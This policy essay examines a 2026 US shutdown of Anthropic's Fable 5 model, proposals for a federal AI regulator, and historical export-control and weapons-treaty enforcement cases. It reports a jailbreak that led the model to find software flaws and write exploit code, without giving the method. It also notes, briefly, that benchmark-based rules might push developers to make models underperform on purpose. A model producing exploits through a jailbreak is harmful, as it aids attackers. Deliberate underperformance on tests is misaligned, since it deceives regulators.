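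Both sides agree that it began when Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

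According to the government, officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof", according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

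A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Another source close to the company said it had told officials about the planned launch several times and nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method got the model to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. All the older models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

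The technical accounts don't really contradict each other, because Amazon's method may have worked as the NSA believed without giving an attacker anything new. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. The officials' best argument is probably that a minor weakness can be an early sign of a more serious one. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was the same as Mythos 5. But both points were just as true on 9 June, when the government allowed the launch.

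### What the government could and couldn't do

The government acted quickly once it had decided to. Users lost access by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. This was possible because people used Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, as the Chinese developer Zhipu does with its models, nobody could have recalled copies that people had downloaded.

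Fable 5 had already been public for three days, though, which might be long enough for a determined attacker. The letter also restricted only foreign access, so Anthropic's American staff could keep using and improving the model. A government worried about what a model might do inside the company, or about the next model, would need a different power.

The legal basis for Lutnick's letter looks weak, because the letter treated remote use of a model as an export. When an engineer in Toronto queries a model on a server in Virginia, only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its sponsors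 thought existing law didn't cover it.

The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual support for using the second power, but knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

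The government withdrew the letter before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) considers the major questions doctrine the suit's most consequential argument. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, which may leave the court with little to decide.

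Anthropic also had trouble knowing what it had to fix. It said that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company eventually trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which another developer could not use as a test for its own model.

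OpenAI soon limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, DW reported. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, concluded in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice. He also concluded that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get a licence. That seems a fair description of late June. Ball added that each week of waiting is expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months.

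### Users in other countries

Foreign access had worried officials before Amazon's report. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would get Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak may have triggered the letter without being the main reason for it.

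Supporters of national law can cite the June shutdown as an impressive example of its reach. One government wrote to one company, and a model became unavailable in every country that evening. No existing international body could have done that. But the allies who lost access had no say in the decision, and neither did countries that use frontier AI without building it. TechCentral, a South African publication, points out that African governments would have no voice in the American bodies proposed since. Rasser worries that unpredictable shutdowns will push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper, nearly as good, and outside an American regulator's authority.

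### Designs for a regulator

Two days before the letter, Amodei had asked for a stronger regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model that fails safety tests. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework to go with the essay. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He prefers a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers pay for and which supervises them under a federal agency. Martijn Rasser's plan for a security review agency appeared nine days later. Ball had already argued in the spring against any single licensing body. *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* proposes relying on transparency laws,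 government testing and private organisations that verify developers' claims.

| | Before release | If a danger appears later | Main protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Compulsory outside tests for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks | Agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on access | Agency acts only on listed violations, possibly only through a court |
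| Hassabis | Review for up to 30 days, voluntary at first and later compulsory | Developers and the body fix serious flaws together; body could coordinate a slowdown | Board includes independent experts |
| Rasser | 30-day review with outside validation and written findings | 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order | Orders lapse if the agency misses its deadlines; courts can review them |
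| Ball | Private verifiers check safety claims | No new power to stop a model | No single body holds the power |

Had Rasser's plan applied in the June case, an emergency review that began on the evening of 11 June would have ended on the 14th, and the agency would then have had up to 30 days to justify any temporary order in writing. Fable 5 might therefore have stayed available two days longer than it did, and a restriction could have lasted until mid-July instead of 30 June. But Rasser suggests that a narrow jailbreak should lead to a patch and monitoring, a more proportionate response that would probably have let customers keep the model throughout.

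The most restrictive option in Anthropic's framework would have made it harder for the agency to act, because the agency could not rely on its own assessment of risk. It could act only if a developer had skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Amazon's report alone would not have met any of these conditions. This restriction would protect a company from a weak accusation, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on strong NSA evidence that the evaluator hadn't seen. Another option in the framework would allow provisional emergency orders that expire unless a court upholds them, which seems better suited to a real emergency.

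The framework would also cover more models than the state laws do. It sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, for developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending. Hassabis would drop the computation test and define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks. That would cover small models that are as capable as large ones, but it might give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the benchmarks.

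Ball argues that general-purpose AI creates too many kinds of risk for one licensing agency to handle, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency. The other designers partly answer the first point by limiting their tests to a few severe dangers. Ball's own plan has a bigger gap, because a private verifier such as METR can tell the public that a developer has understated a risk, but someone else must have the power to act. In June, the commerce secretary had that power.

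Sacks objects to any AI agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He told critics in August that models would queue for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026). A 30-day review is longer than the 18 days the June controls lasted. But a developer that knows a review is coming can use the time to prepare the launch, whereas it can't plan for the loss of a model that customers have already built into their products.

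### Capture and political misuse

A regulatory body that AI companies pay for might go easy on them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools, but use only outside money to define what counts as safe. They also want the body to have guaranteed access to models, because otherwise it could evaluate only what a company chose to show.

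Hassabis partly anticipates this. His proposed standards body would at first develop its tests with the leading developers, and later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would need to hire people who can write such tests, and most of them work for the companies.

Amodei faces a different suspicion, that strict rules would protect Anthropic's position against smaller rivals. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework weaken this objection because they would exempt start-ups. The framework also addresses the temptation to hire the most lenient evaluator, with remedies that include rating evaluators publicly, assigning them at random and paying them from a common industry fund. The new Illinois audit law contains none of these remedies.

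Rasser responds to the fear of capture by arguing that the system was already open to it without an agency. One company's unvalidated report led the government to shut down another company's product. Amazon was in an awkward position because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also developed its own Nova models. There is no evidence that it wanted the shutdown, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's models. But officials who had to publish a validated finding would not need to guess an informant's motives.

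Political misuse is harder to rule out. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Some people saw the June letter as a continuation of that dispute. The request to OpenAI counts against that theory, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order with penalties after its own. The public record is consistent with a real security concern, hostility to Anthropic, or both.

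Rasser would build an agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, which he concedes is now too exposed to politics. To protect the agency, he would give its leaders fixed terms, secure its funding and require written findings. According to Ball's June post, the administration had recently hired a new head for CAISI who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. A fixed term would have made it harder to fire him.

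These safeguards would matter little if officials could ignore the new agency and send another export letter. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any inconvenient company, and TechCentral observes that Hassabis's plan would leave that tool in place. Congress would have to limit the use of export law against hosted models as well as create a regulator, or a government in a hurry would probably send an export letter again because it is faster.

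### What was in place by December 2026

Congress had not created any of these bodies by early December. In July the administration was considering a watchdog modeled on FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of the year. In September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies reached an accord, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and largely about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

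A Republican bill from the summer would give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its supporters hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Under the bill, CAISI would develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry. That would help with the evaluation half of Rasser's plan, but he also wants Congress to write a separate emergency power. Without one, he argues, the government would still resort to export controls even if it had an evaluator.

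The Democrats who take over Congress in January may want something stronger. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to have a charter from Congress to operate. Her proposal is still a framework, not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Members of both parties support compulsory risk rules for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is president.

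In the meantime, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been using its existing powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

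These demands could give federal officials internal records that state officials can't ask for under the state disclosure laws. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models. But the FTC is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, mostly after the fact, and its inquiry was still open months after it began. Its powers are much better suited to acting against a company that misled customers about its safeguards than one that released a dangerous model after describing it accurately.

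## Do enough states pass and enforce the rules?

An American order can take an AI model off American servers, but it does not bind a factory in Malaysia or a shipping agent in Antwerp. When one country refuses a sale, the buyer can look for a supplier in a country with weaker laws. Libya did this for chemical weapons in the 1980s and for nuclear weapons around 2000, with substantial help from private companies both times.

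### How a German company supplied Rabta

Imhausen-Chemie, a small West German firm, played the main part in equipping a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta. From August 1984, West German exporters needed a licence for any chemical plant or equipment that might be suitable for making highly toxic compounds, unless it was going to another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A study from about 1990, available from The Trench (2018), describes how Imhausen evaded this rule. The firm ran two projects, one in Hong Kong and one at Rabta, and called both Pharma 150. It built a real factory in Hong Kong, which gave suppliers a believable destination for pipes and cooling equipment that ended up in Libya.

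Licensing officials had little time to check what applicants told them. About 80 people handled some 80,000 applications a year, or four to five per person every working day, and few had the technical knowledge to assess a chemical plant.

Belgium was an even easier route. Chemicals for Rabta went through Antwerp when Belgian law required no permit for such goods in transit. A shipper could legally enter "Destination sea" on the form, and customs officers physically checked no more than 2% of shipments. The Belgian authorities arrested two middlemen for fraud and forgery but could not prosecute them for the shipments.

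Intelligence agencies noticed the Libyan project early. *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms 1989), a US senator's speech, drew on a chronology that the West German government had given its parliament. The chronology included 24 reports from the BND, the West German foreign intelligence service, between April 1980 and January 1989. Many were vague, and some put the plant in the wrong place. But by July 1985 the West German embassy in Moscow had named Imhausen and the Hong Kong contract. (Helms dated this to 1984, but the entry's position in the chronology suggests 1985.) The BND used satellite pictures to confirm the Rabta site in August 1987, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl received his first briefing in October 1988. So by 1987 the main problem was that officials did not act on what they knew.

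The scandal broke in January 1989, and the legal reform took three years. Some controls came into force in April 1989, but parliament delayed the stronger ones. In March 1990, after a fire at Rabta, Gary Milhollin and Jennifer Weeks complained in *Poison Gas Laws* (The New York Times, 1990) that the reforms were still stalled. The last main part passed in February 1992, according to a federal government report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1992).

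The new rules included a "catch-all" clause, which required a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knew the item was for making weapons. Courts could imprison offenders for up to 15 years, including Germans who worked on such weapons abroad, and could confiscate all the proceeds of an illegal sale. Every exporting company had to make a senior manager personally responsible for compliance. Customs investigators with a judge's order could intercept letters and phone calls before anything had left the country.

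Germany also paid for more people to enforce the rules. The licensing staff grew from about 70 to 228 by early 1992, and company audits rose from 405 in 1989 to 1,051 in 1991. Rietz (2002), in *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium*, gives somewhat different figures for the old system, but they also show that staffing improved relative to the workload, with applications per official falling from nearly 1,200 a year to about 75.

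Rietz, who defended accused exporters in court, thought that someone who wanted to supply Iran could still get a licence by naming Turkey as the destination. He also reported that many of the earlier cases ended in minor penalties or none because the old law was so weak. But Imhausen's former head went to prison on a five-year sentence in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

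The German government warned that its reform could succeed only if all the important exporting countries applied similar standards. It had introduced some rules in a hurry because Britain and the United States had failed to stop goods meant for an Iraqi "supergun" and a Libyan missile project, and those goods were about to leave through Frankfurt airport.

### The Khan network's Malaysian factory

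Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold the technology to other countries through a network of middlemen. Pakistan's controls did little to restrain him. An aide to President Musharraf, quoted by NTI, said that Khan "had a complete blank check" and could buy anything at any price.

Libya approached Khan in 1997 for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes how some of the parts were made near Kuala Lumpur. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed an order worth about 13 million ringgit with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. A Swiss consultant Tahir had recommended supervised the work, took back each drawing when a part was finished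 and wiped the files from the company's computer. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets.

SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. On 4 October 2003, authorities seized five containers from the BBC China, a German-owned ship, at the Italian port of Taranto. The containers held more than 25,000 aluminium parts in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police learned of the seizure five weeks later, when CIA and MI6 officers visited them.

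The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for and that nobody there had broken Malaysian law. The first conclusion deserves some caution because the prime minister's son controlled the company, according to CBS News. The second is easier to believe. Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover such parts, and in October 2005 the cabinet decided that the country's export controls were inadequate, according to the trade ministry's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* (MITI, 2010).

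Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004. Malaysia took much longer. Its lower house approved the Strategic Trade Act on 5 April 2010, a week before a nuclear security summit in Washington that the prime minister was due to attend. In *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggest that he wanted progress to show at the summit, and note that many smuggling cases had gone through Malaysia since the seizure. The act came into force on 1 April 2011, seven and a half years after the ship reached Taranto (MASSA, *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*).

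The act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, and it applies to offences committed abroad by people of any nationality. It would give prosecutors a strong case against a middleman like Tahir. It is less clear whether it would have stopped the shipments. Its catch-all clause applies when an exporter knows or has reason to believe that an unlisted item is for a weapons programme, or when officials say so. If SCOPE's managers knew as little as the police believed, they would have had nothing to report. Listing centrifuge parts as controlled items helps only if somebody recognises them, and Malaysia's nuclear experts could not tell from photographs what the seized parts were for.

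A country needs both a law and officials who act on it. Malaysian police began work within days of the tip but had no suitable law to apply, while West German officials had a law from 1984 but took years to use it properly. Counting laws is much easier than assessing whether officials enforce them.

The Khan network spread its work over many countries to avoid their laws, but this also gave more people a chance to notice it. The aluminium, the machine tools and the finished parts all crossed borders, and the inspection of one ship's cargo in Italy exposed the factory in Malaysia. Even so, Tahir told the police that a second supplier's goods on the same ship went through to Libya, and that another consignment followed two weeks later.

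### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, two months after the Malaysian police report. It binds every UN member, including those that have not joined the weapons treaties. As Albright and colleagues summarise it, each state must:

- give no support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws against the spread of these weapons to non-state actors, and against helping or financing it;
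- control the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials, along with the money and services that could help them spread.

After UN Security Council Resolution 1540, Malaysia could no longer treat its lack of an export control law as a purely domestic matter. But the resolution set no deadline for passing one, and the words "effective" and "appropriate" leave governments a lot of room to decide how strict to be.

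A Security Council committee tracks compliance. Governments send it reports, and it records each country's measures in a standard table called a matrix. According to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the committee was updating these tables in 2026 for a full review in 2027, and had asked governments for new information by the end of May. Its expert group had vacancies, and in March the United States had to brief the Council on the committee's work because the committee still had no chair for the year.

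The committee also matches countries that need help with others that can give it. By August 2025 it had 33 requests from 24 states, according to the United Nations. Training customs officers to recognise a centrifuge part costs more than drafting a law. Several Council members said that developing countries in particular had trouble getting technical help.

### How many states have the laws

| What has been counted | Number | Date |
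|---|---|---|
| States that have reported to the 1540 committee | 185 of 193 | November 2025 |
| States with a national contact point for 1540 | 157 of 193 | March 2026 |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) states with an export control law | 6 of 11 | March 2026 |
| CWC members that report having an implementing law | 166 of 193 | July 2025 |
| CWC members whose law covers all the basic measures | 130 of 193 | July 2025 |
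| BWC members with a law making the banned activities a crime | About half of 144 | 2001 |
| BWC members that sent in at least one confidence-building report | 70 of 139 | 1987–1995 |

The United Nations (2025) figure of 185 looks better than it is, because states can report measures they only plan to take. More than twenty years after a binding resolution required every state to control dual-use exports, five of ASEAN's 11 members still had no dedicated law.

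The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the best data. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) assesses members' laws on seven basic measures, including definitions, prohibitions, penalties and a National Authority. It found that 36 members had laws covering only some of these measures, and 27 had either passed no law or not reported one. In 2021, according to the OPCW, 158 members had laws, 118 of them complete. If the number of complete laws keeps growing by about three a year, as it has since 2021, the remaining 63 members will need until about 2046. They may well take longer, since the governments that found it easiest have probably already acted.

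These figures depend on self-reporting. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally left the others' status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 members without a reported law replied. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had in earlier years, which the OPCW attributed partly to poor record-keeping. But 159 members have submitted the text of at least some of their measures, so outsiders can check some of the reports against the text.

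The BWC figures are too old to be much use as a guide to the present, but they suggest why the treaty is harder to assess. Article IV lets each government choose its own measures, so what counts as a complete law is a matter of judgement. Smith and colleagues describe the confidence-building reports as a way for states to show that they are carrying out the treaty in good faith. A state that submits no report may be hiding something, or may not have had the staff time to complete one.

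West Germany would have scored well on a checklist of rules in 1987. It had a licensing rule for chemical plants, a list of controlled chemicals and customs officers with wide powers to search. Belgium also controlled exports of several key chemicals. The gaps were in staffing, transit and the willingness to act. None of the OPCW's seven basic measures covers whether a state has ever inspected a company or prosecuted a smuggler. The Financial Action Task Force found the same gap between law and practice in finance.

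Counting countries also treats them all alike. A missing law may matter very little in a small island state with no chemical industry, but a bad gap in a major port can undermine the controls of all its neighbours, because a competent smuggler will look for the poorly guarded route.

Companies can fill some of the gaps in state controls. DHL told UN officials that it has central rules for its operations in more than 220 countries and territories, and that it screens shipments and customers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. A sender in a country with no export control law may therefore still have to meet rules set elsewhere. But smugglers can use a less careful carrier, as Imhausen's partners did in Antwerp.

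### Smuggled chips

Advanced AI chips ought to be easier to control than aluminium tubes, because a customs officer can look up the model number of an Nvidia chip. But the chips are small and very valuable, and a buyer can give a false destination for a server, as Imhausen did for a chemical plant.

American prosecutors have brought several cases. According to the US Justice Department, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. They and others had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, a little over half the number in the earlier example of a 10,000-chip data centre. In November 2025 the department announced charges against four people over a scheme to send chips to China through Malaysia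 and Thailand. It alleged that 400 older A100 chips got through and that agents disrupted two later shipments.

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act follows international control lists, so an American restriction on a commercial chip isn't automatically part of Malaysian law. Malaysia's appearance on that route fourteen years after the act came into force therefore doesn't prove that the act has failed. Other transit countries have similar gaps in their law. Singapore charged its three suspects with fraud, and the Belgian middlemen in the Rabta affair faced charges of fraud and forgery. In such cases prosecutors may have to show that somebody lied about the goods, because sending them on was not itself a crime there.

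These prosecutions show that the United States enforces at least some of its export law, but they are a poor guide to how much smuggling succeeds. Many of the advanced chips with no known owner are probably in legal data centres, but outsiders don't know how many.

### Models that anyone can download

The June 2026 shutdown worked because Anthropic had not published its models' weights. Once a company in another country has downloaded a model's weights, it can run the model on its own computers, change it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer's home regulator may be able to stop the next release or punish the developer for the last one, but has no practical way to recall the copies. Weights can be downloaded without passing through a port, unlike the centrifuge parts, which had to go through Dubai and Taranto, where somebody could open the containers.

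In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this problem in the United States, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that American start-ups and large companies are adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

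In this case the developer's regulator is in Beijing and the users are in California. China's rules for AI services offered to the public at home do not appear to cover a model that a Chinese firm publishes only for foreign users, and Beijing would have to choose to extend them. American officials can regulate what American companies do with the models, but they can't inspect the training or require the developer to report an incident.

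The House chairs therefore recommend rules for users. They would bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models as an alternative. Such a ban is enforceable because a federal contractor that breaks it can lose its contract. It would still let a food delivery company use any model, and a procurement rule is unlikely to deter someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

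Encouraging American open models would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but it creates the same problem for other countries. A Brazilian regulator has no more control over weights published in California than an American one has over weights published in Hangzhou. If a model is dangerous enough to need control, the only really effective time to impose it is before publication, and every country with a developer capable of making such a model would have to do so. One release of weights can supply the whole world, whereas a single careless country could supply chemical precursors to only a few customers before somebody noticed.

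### Telling an enforced law from one on paper

According to UNODA, officials at a meeting in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that export controls can no longer be judged by licensing procedures and control lists alone. They said that how early a system spots risks and how well companies' internal checks work matter just as much.

A few countries already have some useful figures, such as staff numbers, applications per official and company audits. These would have revealed West Germany's weakness before Rabta, since an official handling five export applications a day can't examine them with much care. But they measure effort rather than results. The 1992 German report, for example, gave the number of audits but not how many uncovered an illegal export.

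Refusals and prosecutions are harder to interpret. Rietz reported that German officials turned down fewer than 0.2% of applications around 2002, and inferred that companies asked for advice before applying. The low rate could equally mean that officials approved nearly everything. A rise in smuggling convictions might come from better police work or from more smuggling.

Random checks would avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose a government picked 200 exported AI chips at random, visited the places where they were supposed to be and found 190. It would estimate that about 5% of all the exported chips were missing, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%. If the country had exported a million such chips, that would suggest between 30,000 and 90,000 were missing. Repeating the checks every year would show whether enforcement was improving, provided the importing country let the inspectors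 in and nobody could move chips between sites before a visit. For goods in transit, customs could open a small random sample of containers in addition to suspicious ones.

It would also help to publish how long officials took to act on a warning. In the Rabta case, about 17 months passed between the satellite confirmation and the public scandal that led to reform. Neither a law's text nor a matrix would show such a delay. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI could flag inconsistencies in a government's reports. This might catch careless mistakes, but it would help less if a government repeated the same false account every year.

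Counting prosecutions would make little sense for open-weight models, because publishing the weights is usually legal. More useful records would show which developers tested a model before publishing it, who saw the results, and whether any government has ever persuaded or ordered a developer to withhold a model. Even a country with an excellent AI law might have no record of such an intervention.

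## What happens when the state itself breaks the ban?

The most serious objection to relying on national law is that the government may be breaking the ban itself. Random checks on chips or shipping containers help only a government that wants to find violations, and a government that is breaking the ban would rather hide them. The Soviet Union is the best-known example.

### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. A few months later it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Soviet and American negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from an earlier British draft. The treaty came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet Union breached it from the start.

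Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of biotechnology institutes. Their secret task was to use genetic engineering to create dangerous microbes that had never existed in nature. The institutes also did some civilian research, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*. That research must have made the cover more convincing.

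Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of the main institutes. In 1974 the defence ministry offered him a laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he realised what the laboratory was for only after it was running. Officially, his staff worked on vaccines and crop protection.

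The institutes were supervised. According to a talk at the University of Maryland (2013) on the programme's history, a directorate of the General Staff ran the military side and a Military Industrial Commission oversaw the whole effort. Soviet oversight was probably very good, if domestic oversight means only that a government knows what its own laboratories are doing.

American intelligence had watched the programme for decades, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* describes Soviet compliance as an open question from 1975. But nobody in the West knew how big the programme was. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed when he defected in October 1989 that it was ten times larger than American or British estimates. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists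 were experts on deadly pathogens, so many people had kept the secret for more than 14 years.

The lack of verification may also have made the violation worse. In a history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue that Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was still making biological weapons. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that American intelligence had helped spread this belief with false stories after the American programme ended in 1969. Inspectors in American laboratories might have corrected this belief, although Soviet leaders who were cheating might not have believed them.

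### How much a clean report is worth

A calculation shows how much depends on the regulator's honesty. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries, 100 harbour a violation and 900 do not. Each country has a regulator that can detect 80% of violations and never makes a false accusation.

If all regulators are honest, they report 80 of the 100 violations and miss 20. Those 20 violating countries and the 900 innocent ones get clean reports, 920 in total. If regulators always hide their countries' violations, all 1,000 countries get clean reports. If regulators hide violations half the time, 50 stay hidden. Regulators look honestly for the other 50, report 40 and miss 10, so 60 violating countries get clean reports.

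| | Honest regulator | Hides half of violations | Hides every violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating countries with a clean report | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Innocent countries with a clean report | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that a country with a clean report has a violation | 20/920 = 2.2% | 60/960 = 6.3% | 100/1,000 = 10% |

More generally, let p be the initial chance of a violation, d the share the regulator can detect and h the chance that it hides what it could find. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is

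p[1 − d(1 − h)] / (p[1 − d(1 − h)] + 1 − p)

The numbers are invented, but two results don't depend much on them. The first is that better detection does little to make up for dishonest reporting. If regulators in the middle column could detect every violation instead of 80%, the chance would fall only from 6.3% to 5.3%. The second is that a foreign inspector who caught just 40% of violations, but whom the government could not silence, would be as informative as the national regulator in that column.

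Second, most of the violators with clean reports may be governments. The middle column also describes a world in which half of all violations are private and regulators look for them honestly, while the other half are state programmes that regulators always hide. In that world, 50 of the 60 violators with clean reports would be governments. A clean report from a competent national regulator is therefore good evidence that a company is not breaking the ban, but almost no evidence that the state is not running a programme like Biopreparat.

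### How inspectors traced Iraq's growth media

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council sent the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to disarm Iraq. Its inspectors could go anywhere at any time, and Iraq remained under economic sanctions while they worked. Few governments would accept these terms voluntarily. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, warns in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that many of the lessons from Iraq may not apply elsewhere.

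Iraq said it had only ever had a small biological research programme, with ten staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in autumn 1994 the inspectors reviewed everything they knew and tried to account for the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. Growth media are nutrients for cultivating bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a weapons plant needs tonnes.

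That April, the United Nations (1995) reported that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg of these media a year, but that a single Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg in 1988. This was at least 195 years' supply of a product guaranteed for four to five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally buy packs of 1 kg or less because the media spoil quickly once opened.

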